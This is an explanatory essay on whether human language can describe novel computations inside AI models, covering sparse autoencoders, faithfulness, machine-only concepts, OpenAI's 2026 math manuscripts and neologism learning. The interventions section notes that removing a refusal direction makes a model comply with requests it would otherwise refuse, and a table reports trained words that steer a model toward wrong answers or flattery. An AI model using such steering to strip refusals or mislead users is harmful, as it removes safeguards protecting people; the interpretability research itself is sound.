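# Whether human language can describe new kinds of computation inside AI models, and what that means for explaining them

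## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its builders do not write the rules for making these predictions. They start with random values for billions or trillions of internal numbers, called parameters, and give the model a huge body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the parameters so that the correct continuation becomes slightly more likely, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains. After trillions of predictions, the model can write fluent prose.

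Interpretability research tries to find out how AI models work internally. Researchers mostly state their results in ordinary sentences, for example that one part of a model detects French or that another keeps track of who is speaking. A model learns its words from text that people wrote, but its internal methods come from the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters to improve predictions whether or not anybody has a name for the resulting method. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". There is therefore no guarantee that words learned from people can accurately describe the methods a model uses.

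It is still unclear how wide the gap is. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) holds that training on human text does not force a model's internal states to line up with familiar human concepts. Its main example is AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Because AlphaZero never saw a human game, it is weak evidence about a model trained on text from the internet. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) lean the other way in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, where they say that a model likely cannot represent a concept that is absent from its training data. Both claims can be true, because text may contain a pattern that it never describes. English speakers wrote "big red barn" and not "red big barn" long before grammarians stated a rule about it, and a model trained only on those speakers' writing would learn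 the order without seeing the rule. An unprecedented computation is a method or distinction that a model uses but that no text in its training data describes.

### How a language model computes

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model swaps each token for a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, every layer contains two kinds of component that read the current lists and add something to them. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so that the list at "it" can take in something from "the kettle" a few words earlier. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately and transform what they find there. If h_ℓ stands for the lists after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

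h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the lists once attention has made its addition. After the last layer the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process runs again.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Each layer adds to the list it receives, so an activation is the sum of the starting list and every contribution up to that point, and a researcher can ask which component contributed what. The computation is the whole series of steps from input to output. A tool that reads a single activation shows the information the model holds at one step, but may show little about how that information got there or what happens next.

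Anyone with access to the model can record all of these numbers exactly, rerun the experiment and get the same values. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) find it strange that researchers have complete knowledge of the parts and still do not understand the system.

### Features, dictionaries and interventions

A single neuron, which is one number inside an MLP, turned out to be a poor place to look for meaning because it often responds to several things that seem unrelated. A popular hypothesis, still unproven for large models, is that models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

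A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for some property and that researchers can measure or change. Often it is a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in the list. The more of that mixture an activation contains, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict when a concept is present and to affect what the model does about it. They allow that a concept may have no natural human description, but elsewhere in the same survey they tie the word "feature" to concepts that humans can interpret. The present question requires the broad usage, because the narrow one would settle the disputed cases by definition.

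To find features without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that rebuilds each activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz, where the list z gives the amount of each entry and is mostly zeros. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the network's total use of the dictionary, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for using fewer entries. The dictionary usually has several times more entries than the activation has dimensions.

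The dictionary's entries have no names. Researchers usually name one by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking another language model what they have in common. These labels can be poor. Feldhus and Kopf report an early exercise in which GPT-4 labeled single neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then used each label to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to given text. The predictions scored 0.8 or better, out of a maximum of 1, for only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons. Neurons mix unrelated things and SAE features tend to be cleaner, so this result doesn't establish how well SAE features can be labeled, but it does show that finding a pattern is a separate task from naming it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted the theory that features are sparse and combine by simple addition. The dictionary may have no entry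 for a distinction that a model stores in some other form.

A pattern can also track a property perfectly without affecting the model's output. Researchers test for this with an intervention, in which they change an internal state and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. They may amplify a feature, delete it, or record activations from one prompt and paste them into the model's run on another. If a direction represents refusal, adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Interventions are the best evidence in the field, but their results can be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function, so an unchanged output does not prove that a part was unused. Even if changing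 the refusal direction has the predicted effect, the model may also represent refusal in other places.

An explanation of a model is faithful if it describes what the model actually does, rather than merely sounding plausible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a weak standard, behavioural faithfulness, from a stronger one, explanatory faithfulness. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the model. In an explanatorily faithful one, the intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. A description of an abacus would correctly predict a pocket calculator's answer to every sum, but it would be wrong about how the calculator works. How close the match must be depends on the purpose, because guaranteeing a system's safety requires a more detailed explanation than adjusting its tone slightly.

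### What may be new, and what it means to describe it

Arguments about "alien" AI tend to conflate several meanings of the word. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that writers have applied it to superhuman ability, to goals that diverge from human intentions, and to scientific ideas that people would have been unlikely to think of but can follow once they hear them. None of these requires an internal distinction that people lack. High performance in particular is weak evidence for or against such a distinction. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of AlphaZero's chess, lists sheer computing power as one possible source of superhuman play, alongside new ways of reasoning over what people already know and knowledge that people do not yet have. A system may therefore perform well by doing something familiar very fast, and even a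 weak system may rely on a distinction that nobody has named.

A model could contain a concept, an algorithm, or a combination of steps that is new to people. A concept is a way of grouping cases, so that some count as alike and others do not. An algorithm is a sequence of steps. A new combination arranges individually familiar steps in a way nobody has written down. It should be the easiest of the three to describe because every part already has a name, though the description may be too long for anyone to follow. A new algorithm can be described to the extent that the things it operates on can be. For a new concept, there may be no existing word to start from.

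"Describe" can also mean different things. It can mean designation, which is reliably picking out an internal state by a label, coordinates or a procedure. It can mean saying what the state does. Or it can mean getting a person to understand the state well enough to apply that understanding to new cases.

Suppose a railway company uses a language model to sort complaints, and researchers find a feature in it, number 2071 in their dictionary. The feature is active on complaints about a cold carriage, a lost umbrella and a garbled announcement, but inactive on dozens that look much the same. The researchers can easily designate the feature, because its number and direction identify it in any new complaint. To learn what it does, they have to intervene. When they amplify it, the model refers 70 complaints in 100 to a human agent, and when they suppress it, the model refers 10, so the feature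 promotes referral. They then show a clerk 200 complaints, with the ones that activate 2071 marked, and ask her to sort a fresh batch. She does no better than guessing. She can designate the feature and state its effect, but she doesn't know what the complaints have in common. Another clerk might learn to recognize them reliably after a month and still be unable to state the rule.

There would be less to argue about if only the arrangement of the method's steps were new. If the model merely checked the date of travel before the type of ticket, an order no staff manual gives, one clause would be enough to designate the method, describe what it does and make it clear to the clerk.

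### Two overlapping sets

The standard picture in this debate comes from Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google. It has two overlapping circles, H for what humans can represent and M for what machines can. In a Stanford lecture, *Model Interpretability & Editing* (2023), Kim placed "this dog is fluffy" in the human circle. She placed move 37 in the part of M outside H. The program AlphaGo played that move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and it baffled commentators. In her 2022 keynote at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Kim called for a language that would let people learn from AI. ICLR's *Beyond interpretability* describes this language as imperfect but useful.

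She compares the gap to one between human cultures. The Korean word *jeong* means an affection that is more than liking and less than love, is never romantic and only grows with time. A foreigner can learn that much from a sentence, but would need to learn a good deal about Korea to understand the word properly. She argues that machines share far less with people than Koreans share with foreigners, so the region M − H may be very large and is the likely source of unexpected behaviour.

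Kim's evidence that ignoring this region harms research comes from her own field. In *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), she recounts that for years researchers explained image classifiers with maps that marked which pixels mattered to a decision. In 2018 she and her colleagues scrambled the parameters of a trained network, which made its predictions random, and found that the maps looked virtually the same as before. She blames the habit of pretending that M equals H. That is a fair explanation of why people found the maps convincing, but the experiment shows only that the maps were not faithful to the network, not whether the network held any concept that people lack. Move 37 has a similar weakness as an example, because the surprising move is an output and we can only infer that some general concept lay behind it. Kim herself allows that players can perhaps make sense of the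 move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but says they do not know how to generalise it.

The boundaries of M and H are also less sharp than the circles show. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that the concepts in the overlap are really the same for models and humans. They expect that a model's concept of sentiment, for example, would differ from the human one on close inspection. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide M − H further, using "alien concepts" only for those that people could not understand even with effort and good explanations. The other concepts in M − H are merely unfamiliar, and people can move them into H by learning them.

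Another prediction about Kim's circles predates her drawing of them. On 1 November 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which describes what Olah, then head of an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected to happen as models improved. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are hard to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Concepts become clearer again as models improve further. Olah had found them clearer in InceptionV1, an image classifier, than in its weaker predecessor AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Hubinger warned that this was his interpretation of Olah's beliefs and might not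 match them. His own view was that models become harder to understand past that point because of the limits of a human overseer, and that an overseer with AI assistance might not have this problem.

Olah based the upward part of that curve on experience with image classifiers, but the downward part was conjecture. The curve also requires a definite "human level", and current systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If Olah was right, models would turn towards alien concepts at different times in different subjects, so a single model could be past that point in some subjects but not in others.

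### Three positions

One view is that people can describe any internal method of a model in existing words, if the description can be as long as necessary. Hewitt and colleagues answer that nobody can think or work with such long descriptions, so people need neologisms, new words for what machines have learned. Pierucci and colleagues go further, proposing that models may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, and which researchers could label and manipulate but not interpret.

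Evidence can bear on much of this disagreement. Researchers who have taken a model's algorithm apart can check whether the method is new or a known one in an unfamiliar form. They can also test whether a model's explanation describes the method it used or is just the explanation a person would have given. Natural language autoencoders are paired models that turn an activation into text and rebuild the activation from the text, so it matters a great deal how much is lost in the process and whether anyone could detect the loss. If people can learn a concept that a machine formed first, that concept was never alien in the strict sense. It is also unclear whether someone who has to approve or correct a model's behaviour needs what the clerk was missing, since for some decisions it could be enough to know that feature 2071 is active and what it does.

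## The view that existing language is enough

English has a finite vocabulary but no longest sentence, because a speaker can always add another clause. People can also understand sentences that nobody has said before, such as one about a left-handed dentist on a submarine, if they know the words. The meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and on how grammar joins them, a property linguists call compositionality. If people can describe a new situation by combining old words, perhaps they can describe a new computation in the same way, even if it has no name.

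In the 1970s, the philosopher Jerrold Katz made a more general claim, known as the effability principle, that every natural language has some sentence to express each thought. The sentence only has to be one that the language's grammar allows, so it may be far too long for anyone to say aloud.

Compositionality does not prove that Katz was right. A language whose only words were "red", "blue" and "and" would have infinitely many sentences, but none of them would describe a smell. Katz also needs the basic vocabulary to be rich enough, and a counting argument suggests that no vocabulary could be, because there are more possible properties than finite sentences. Katz's principle is also hard to apply to AI, because it covers thoughts, and it is unclear whether a list of 5,000 numbers inside a model counts as a thought. A defender of existing language can avoid that question by arguing from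 how a network is built.

### Writing the network out

Suppose one neuron in a small network receives three numbers. One English sentence can describe its whole operation: multiply the first number by 0.8, the second by −0.3 and the third by 0.5, add the results, and replace the sum with zero if it is negative. Attention heads need exponentials and division, and English has words for those too. A trained model has a finite number of parameters and performs a finite number of such steps on each input, so somebody could in principle write them all out without needing a new word. The argument covers every computation in the model, including unprecedented ones, so existing language can at least refer to anything the model does.

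The text would be extremely long. Reading out a billion parameters at one per second, without sleeping, would take nearly 32 years. More seriously, someone could use the text to work out the model's reply to a complaint about a cold carriage and still not know which steps had mattered. To learn whether a politer complaint would have got a different reply, she would have to start again. Hewitt and colleagues compare an exhaustive map of a network's parts to the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all the connections in its nervous system, but the map has not been enough to explain how the system works.

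An explanation must leave out most of the listing. It picks out the steps the result depends on, groups cases that the model treats alike, and lets a person predict the result in a new case with less work than running the model. Hewitt and colleagues, who want new words, concede that any concept may have a long description in existing words. The disagreement is about how short and usable that description can be.

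History gives some grounds for optimism. Around the year 820 in Baghdad, the mathematician al-Khwarizmi explained how to solve problems such as "a square and ten roots equal thirty-nine". He had no symbol for an unknown and no equals sign. His method was to halve the number of roots, which gives five, and multiply that by itself to get twenty-five. Adding the thirty-nine makes sixty-four, whose root is eight, and taking away the five leaves three. A reader could apply these instructions to a fresh problem at once. Later notation compressed them. For x² + bx = c, the positive solution is

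x = √((b/2)² + c) − b/2,

and today a teacher can refer to the whole thing as "the quadratic formula". Anyone who doesn't know that phrase can trade it for the symbols, and the symbols for al-Khwarizmi's words. Defenders of existing language can therefore accept any amount of new terminology, provided that each new term has a definition in older ones. Such a term saves time but does not let people say anything that they could not have said before.

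The historical record is a biased sample, though, because it consists mostly of things that people succeeded in describing. Al-Khwarizmi also understood his method before he wrote it down, whereas nobody starts out understanding how a neural network does its computation.

### How much a text can hold

The description length of something is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to pick it out from the alternatives in an agreed code. It can be far shorter than a full listing. For example, the phrase "the first million digits of π" identifies a sequence that would fill a thick book. Most strings can't be shortened much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Trained networks are not random strings, and some of them may have very short descriptions, but this isn't guaranteed.

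The same arithmetic puts a limit on what a passage of text can convey about one activation. Suppose that the passage is 500 tokens long and that each token comes from a vocabulary of 100,000. One token can then carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, and the passage at most

500 × 16.6 ≈ 8,300 bits.

An activation of 5,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds 80,000 bits. That is more than the passage can hold, so on average something like 2^71,700 possible activations would have to share each text.

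Language can still hold this much information. A text of about 4,800 tokens could encode all 80,000 bits, which is long but not absurd. Many of the bits also matter little, since engineers often store such numbers at 8 bits with little loss in performance. And a model never produces most of the possible activations. At a given layer and position, prompts of 500 tokens can produce no more different activations than there are different prompts, so the prompt, layer and position together identify the activation exactly. But a copy of the prompt doesn't explain what the model computed from it.

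The lost bits matter only if they affect behaviour. In the railway company's complaint sorter, suppose that feature 2071, which sends complaints to a human agent, accounts for a thousandth of the variation in the activations. A text could then preserve the other 99.9 per cent but omit the feature that determines where the complaint goes. Another text might preserve almost nothing except the strength of that feature, and that would be enough for the manager who allocates staff. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that its autoencoders for Anthropic's Claude models recover between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance in the activations. Those figures don't show whether the missing part affects what the model does.

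Ordinary prose also carries much less information than the ceiling allows. A text reaches 16.6 bits per token only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at every point, and real sentences are more predictable than that. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English passages, and in 1951 he estimated that English carries about one bit per letter. At four letters to a token, 500 tokens carry roughly 2,000 bits. Some of those bits only distinguish between phrasings with much the same content, such as "the model plans to rhyme on *rabbit*" and "it has *rabbit* in mind for the rhyme".

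Pressure to pack more into its text can therefore lead a system to stop writing normal English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training objective does not require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. They keep it readable by first training the system on summaries of text and by penalizing drift.

### New mathematics in familiar words

In October 2026, OpenAI provided unusually direct evidence for the view that existing language is enough when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts contain claimed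 solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, written in the usual mathematical English of definitions, lemmas and proofs. If many of them are correct, a machine has expressed in human language results that no person had written before.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the families, chosen because their problems are famous, for the devices that made each proof work. Many were established methods in new settings. Xie provisionally judged others to be new, meaning that the search found no precedent for them, though their parts are classical. One of these belongs to a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find approximate solutions. The survey uses three existing words to name it, "latent alphabet gadget", and describes it as a decoder with added noise that rarely changes the output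 of an honest decoder but exposes certain simpler substitutes. Xie found no new foundational theory in the sample.

A defender of existing language would predict roughly this, but new arrangements of known parts are easy to describe, so the finding is weak evidence about harder cases. The survey also covers only a tenth of the families, its literature searches were incomplete, and AI systems did the initial readings. One example in it suggests that the descriptions are usable. Xie used a lemma from a manuscript about circuits three layers deep to derive a result for circuits of every fixed depth, with the proof to appear separately. If that proof is correct, the manuscript explained a method well enough for somebody to apply it elsewhere, though perhaps not without a machine's help.

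All of this depends on the mathematics being sound, and much of it remains unchecked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied. The company revised fourteen more. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an AI checking tool, which Liu works on, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI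 preprints, though a mistake in a proof can be anything from a slip to a fatal gap.

A successful Lean check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, so the check did not reveal the error in the English proof.

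They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof from a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five because it sums a different series. Anyone who reads the paper to learn what the computer verified will get some of the steps wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent a solution. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

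Even a flawless manuscript would describe the mathematics without explaining how the model produced it. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas, mostly without proofs, and other mathematicians could verify them without learning how he had found them. Similarly, a correct proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would explain why the conjecture is true, but not what in the network's activations led it to try a noisy decoder or which alternatives it considered and rejected. OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. At best, these record what the model wrote while working toward the answer, which may differ from what it computed.

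Mathematics is also an easy case for existing language. Its terms are defined from a few basic notions, so a new object comes with a description almost automatically, whereas features produced by an optimiser come with no definition.

### Whether a long description explains anything

Some of the manuscripts run to 200 pages, and they can also be hard to follow. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Even if every word in such a paper is familiar, it explains nothing to an expert who can't follow it. The same would be true of a 200-page account of how a model comes to refuse a request.

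Liu describes a more extreme case. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of Claude. He released it as a Lean file, reportedly 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. If the file is sound, it proves the theorem, but no person will ever read all of it. Any understanding of the proof will have to come from the note or from later work.

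Mathematicians had a long debate of this kind after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The computer worked through more cases than anyone could inspect, and mathematicians disagreed about whether this counted as a proof. Liu points out that people had found the argument that reduced infinitely many maps to a finite list of cases. A mathematician can keep that argument in mind and leave the cases to the computer. A defender of existing language would want an account of a neural network to work in the same way, with a short argument at the top and the details available underneath.

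Definitions keep the top level of a description short. The total length of a description is the length of its definitions plus the length of the text that uses them. If a 50-word phrase occurs 1,000 times, writing it out each time takes 50,000 words, while defining a single word for it takes about 1,050. For a phrase that occurs only once, a definition makes the text slightly longer. Definitions can also build on one another. If each term is defined using ten simpler ones, a term six levels up stands for a million basic items, but a reader who takes it one level at a time never has to follow more than ten terms at once.

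A sparse autoencoder applies this idea to activations. If its dictionary has 40,000 entries and 50 of them are enough to approximate any one activation, identifying those 50 takes about 550 bits, and giving the amount of each at 8 bits takes another 400. The total of about 950 bits would fit into a page of ordinary prose, whereas the raw numbers take 80,000 bits. But the description relies on the dictionary, so a reader would have to know 40,000 labels, which by some estimates is about as many words as an adult English speaker knows, and the labels would have to be right.

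Writing can also be unreadable because the writer wrote it badly, and then someone else can fix it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Liu recounts that nine mathematicians then verified the argument and explained it. Models do seem to build proofs in their own way. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each cited. Proofs from different runs of the AI resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled the human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to differ where the proofs were more complex. People have taught this geometry for more than two thousand years, so a model can prove something in an unusual way without using anything indescribable.

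Defining new terms shortens an explanation only if people can use the terms without going back to the definitions. A driver can talk about the brake without understanding hydraulics because very little else in the car depends on what happens inside the brake line. If the parts of a network depend on one another's fine details, naming the parts will hide details the reader needs. Engineers design machines in separable parts so that people can repair them, but language models are trained only to predict better. Some networks still have simple descriptions, such as a small one trained on modular addition, whose method fits into a few lines of trigonometry. Failing to find a short description of a large model would not show that none exists, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object. A defender of existing language can therefore always reply that the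 right definitions have yet to be found, which makes the view very hard to refute and of little use to somebody who has to explain a model now.

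## The view that new words are needed

Researchers need a way to refer to things they have not yet defined. Hewitt and colleagues want interpretability researchers to coin words for this purpose. They describe the whole field as a communication problem, in which people need words to describe what machines have learned and to convey exactly what they mean to machines. They assume that humans and machines group the world differently, and argue mainly about what to do if that is true.

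### What a new word would add

Hewitt and colleagues give the "sentiment neuron" as an example of a misleading label. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI gave this name to a single number inside a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Readers will tend to assume that the number matches human sentiment in other ways too, for instance that a sarcastic "great, another delay" registers as negative, which may or may not be true. Hewitt and colleagues would call it sentiment_M, with M for machine, so that readers expect it to differ from human sentiment until someone has checked.

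A catalogue number would serve as the same warning, since nobody assumes anything about feature 2071 in the railway company's complaint sorter because of its name. But Hewitt and colleagues also think that successful words settle at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys very little. A full record of a network's calculations is too specific in the same way, and a test of its outputs alone is too general. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a word that researchers create for one experiment has not gone through the kind of selection that "doomscroll" survived when many people found it useful in conversation.

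People can also combine words, as English speakers do when they form "houseboat" from "house" or ask for a bigger house. If the railway's researchers taught their model the word "wob" for whatever feature 2071 responds to, they could ask it to list complaints that are wob but not urgent. The clerk who couldn't see what the marked complaints had in common would still not know. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They recommend starting with concepts just beyond what the learner already knows, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who wrote about what a learner can do with help but not alone.

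### Replies to the alternatives

Hewitt and colleagues concede that any machine concept may have a long description in existing words, but they still see a need for new ones. Without the word "house", they say, a speaker would have to describe one every time and could not use the word to express more complex ideas. A defender of existing language, who accepts any new term that can be defined in older ones, can reply that "house" is only an abbreviation. Hewitt and colleagues, however, use examples to give a new word its meaning, roughly as a child learns "dog" from seeing dogs, and hope that a definition will follow.

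Other researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself, because larger models have become much better at human tasks such as writing poems and code. Hewitt and colleagues answer that one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's response drastically, and that machines that outperform people will widen the gap. The first point is stronger, because it shows that current models respond differently to prompts a person would treat as the same, whereas superhuman performance need not involve a new concept. But these responses may be too irregular for any word to describe, so they are better evidence that the gap exists than that new words would close it.

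They also reject the hope that a complete map of a model's circuits would be enough. One reason is the roundworm, and another is that such maps do not scale well to large models. It is also unclear where the mapping should stop, since one could go on to map the individual units, then the silicon, then its atoms. These are objections to relying on a map alone, and a partial map, such as the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, could still supply the things that need names.

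### How to teach a model a word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Their method, neologism learning, first adds one token to the model's vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token it reads, and the researchers start the new token with a copy of the vector for an unrelated word. They then add "Give me a *c* answer", where *c* is the new token, to ordinary questions such as how to get promoted. They pair each question with a chosen answer that has the property they want *c* to stand for and a rejected answer in the model's usual style.

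Training changes the vector of *c* and freezes every other parameter, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent from the prompt. If E_c is the vector and D the set of examples, the objective is

min over E_c of the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻) over D,

where x is the question with its added sentence, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. To define L, let Δ⁺ be the change that training has made to the log-probability of the chosen answer, and Δ⁻ the same for the rejected answer. Then

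L = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)) − log σ(βΔ⁺).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. The first term falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. The second term falls only if the chosen answer becomes more probable in its own right. With β at 0.2, the loss starts at 1.39. If Δ⁺ reaches 5 and Δ⁻ reaches −5, it drops to 0.44. If both answers become less probable, with Δ⁺ at −5 and Δ⁻ at −15, the lead is the same but the loss is 1.44. (The formula in the 2025 version of the paper has a plus sign that appears to be a misprint. The version here agrees with the one in Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, a small replication.)

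The researchers trained words for seven simple properties, using 700 questions with three samples of each, and tested them on 100 other questions. They measured what share of the distance between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples each word covered:

score = (result − normal) / (training examples − normal).

Gemma's normal answers averaged 787 words and the examples for "short text" averaged 90. A score of 105 per cent therefore means answers of about 55 words, shorter than the examples. The first column of figures in the table gives the scores for the trained words. The other columns give the scores when the researchers replaced each word with the model's own description of its meaning. The rows are ordered by how well the long descriptions worked.

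| Property | Trained word | Long description | Best synonym | Most common synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% | 13% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% | 36% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% | 17% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% | 23% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% | −1% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% | 2% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% | 25% |

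The researchers also tried to teach Gemma a word without training, by putting ten examples of its use in the prompt. On five of the properties, this method scored 46 per cent on average, compared with 101 per cent for the trained words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model, scored 86 per cent from ten examples, so a capable model can learn a new word without anyone training a vector for it.

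The words combined with ordinary language, but not always well. When a prompt asked for two properties at once, the average score was 52 per cent. Training on more varied sentences, some with "not" in them, raised this to 76 per cent, but a further change that kept the vectors at a normal size lowered it to 54. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, got better results with words for procedures. They trained one word for moving the digits of a number one place to the right and another for marking each digit as odd or even, and a small model could then apply both to the same number, although the two words had not been trained together. Each "word" was a string of 20 trained vectors. Longer strings worked well on the combinations used in training but worse on an operation held out of it, which fits the argument about levels of detail.

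### Asking the model what the word means

The researchers taught Gemma to respond to the new words without showing it any definitions, and were surprised that it could often describe them anyway. Asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such responses lacked complete or meaningful content and were "like a digital shrug". Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. If it were reliable, researchers could train a word on behaviour they did not understand and ask the model to explain it.

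A fluent definition could still be made up, so they checked each one with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the trained word in the prompt with the model's definition and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. To get the long descriptions in the table, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and almost the same questions without the word, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the answers into one instruction. These instructions averaged 83 per cent, close to the 92 per cent for the words themselves.

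This figure overstates what Gemma could explain, because Gemini could use the style of Gemma's answers as well as their content. Gemma's answers about the word for frequent use of "like" were full of "like", and the researchers suspect that Gemini based its instruction on that habit. They fairly describe the score as a measure of all the useful information in the answers.

The wrong-answer result exposes a gap in the test. The training examples came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. The description was an instruction to reply with a randomly chosen word or a random string of characters, and it scored 127 per cent because the judge counted such replies as wrong answers. But if the trained word makes Gemma state falsehoods in good English, the description is wrong and still passes. Plug-in evaluation can expose a definition that has no effect, but it will pass one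 that produces the right score by a different route.

### Synonyms that people do not recognise

In an early experiment, the researchers prompted Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. The reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a pronunciation, and listed "lack" among the synonyms. Although this looked like a failure, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request shortened the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been exposed to the trained word, from 37 sentences to 4.

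Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, an existing word that steers a model the way the neologism does, although people see no connection between the two. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that asking Gemma in plain English for a single-sentence answer does not produce the clipped tone that "lack" and the trained word both produce. On that account, "lack" describes what the vector learned better than the researchers' own label does. They suspected the same kind of mismatch behind the sentiment neuron.

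The example is striking, but it doesn't show that only machines share the synonym. The researchers judged the connection odd themselves, and a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something minimal was wanted. The form of the request may explain part of the effect, since asking Gemma for an "accurate" answer also closed 27 per cent of the gap to short text. It can't explain all of the effect, because asking for a "record" answer left the number of sentences unchanged.

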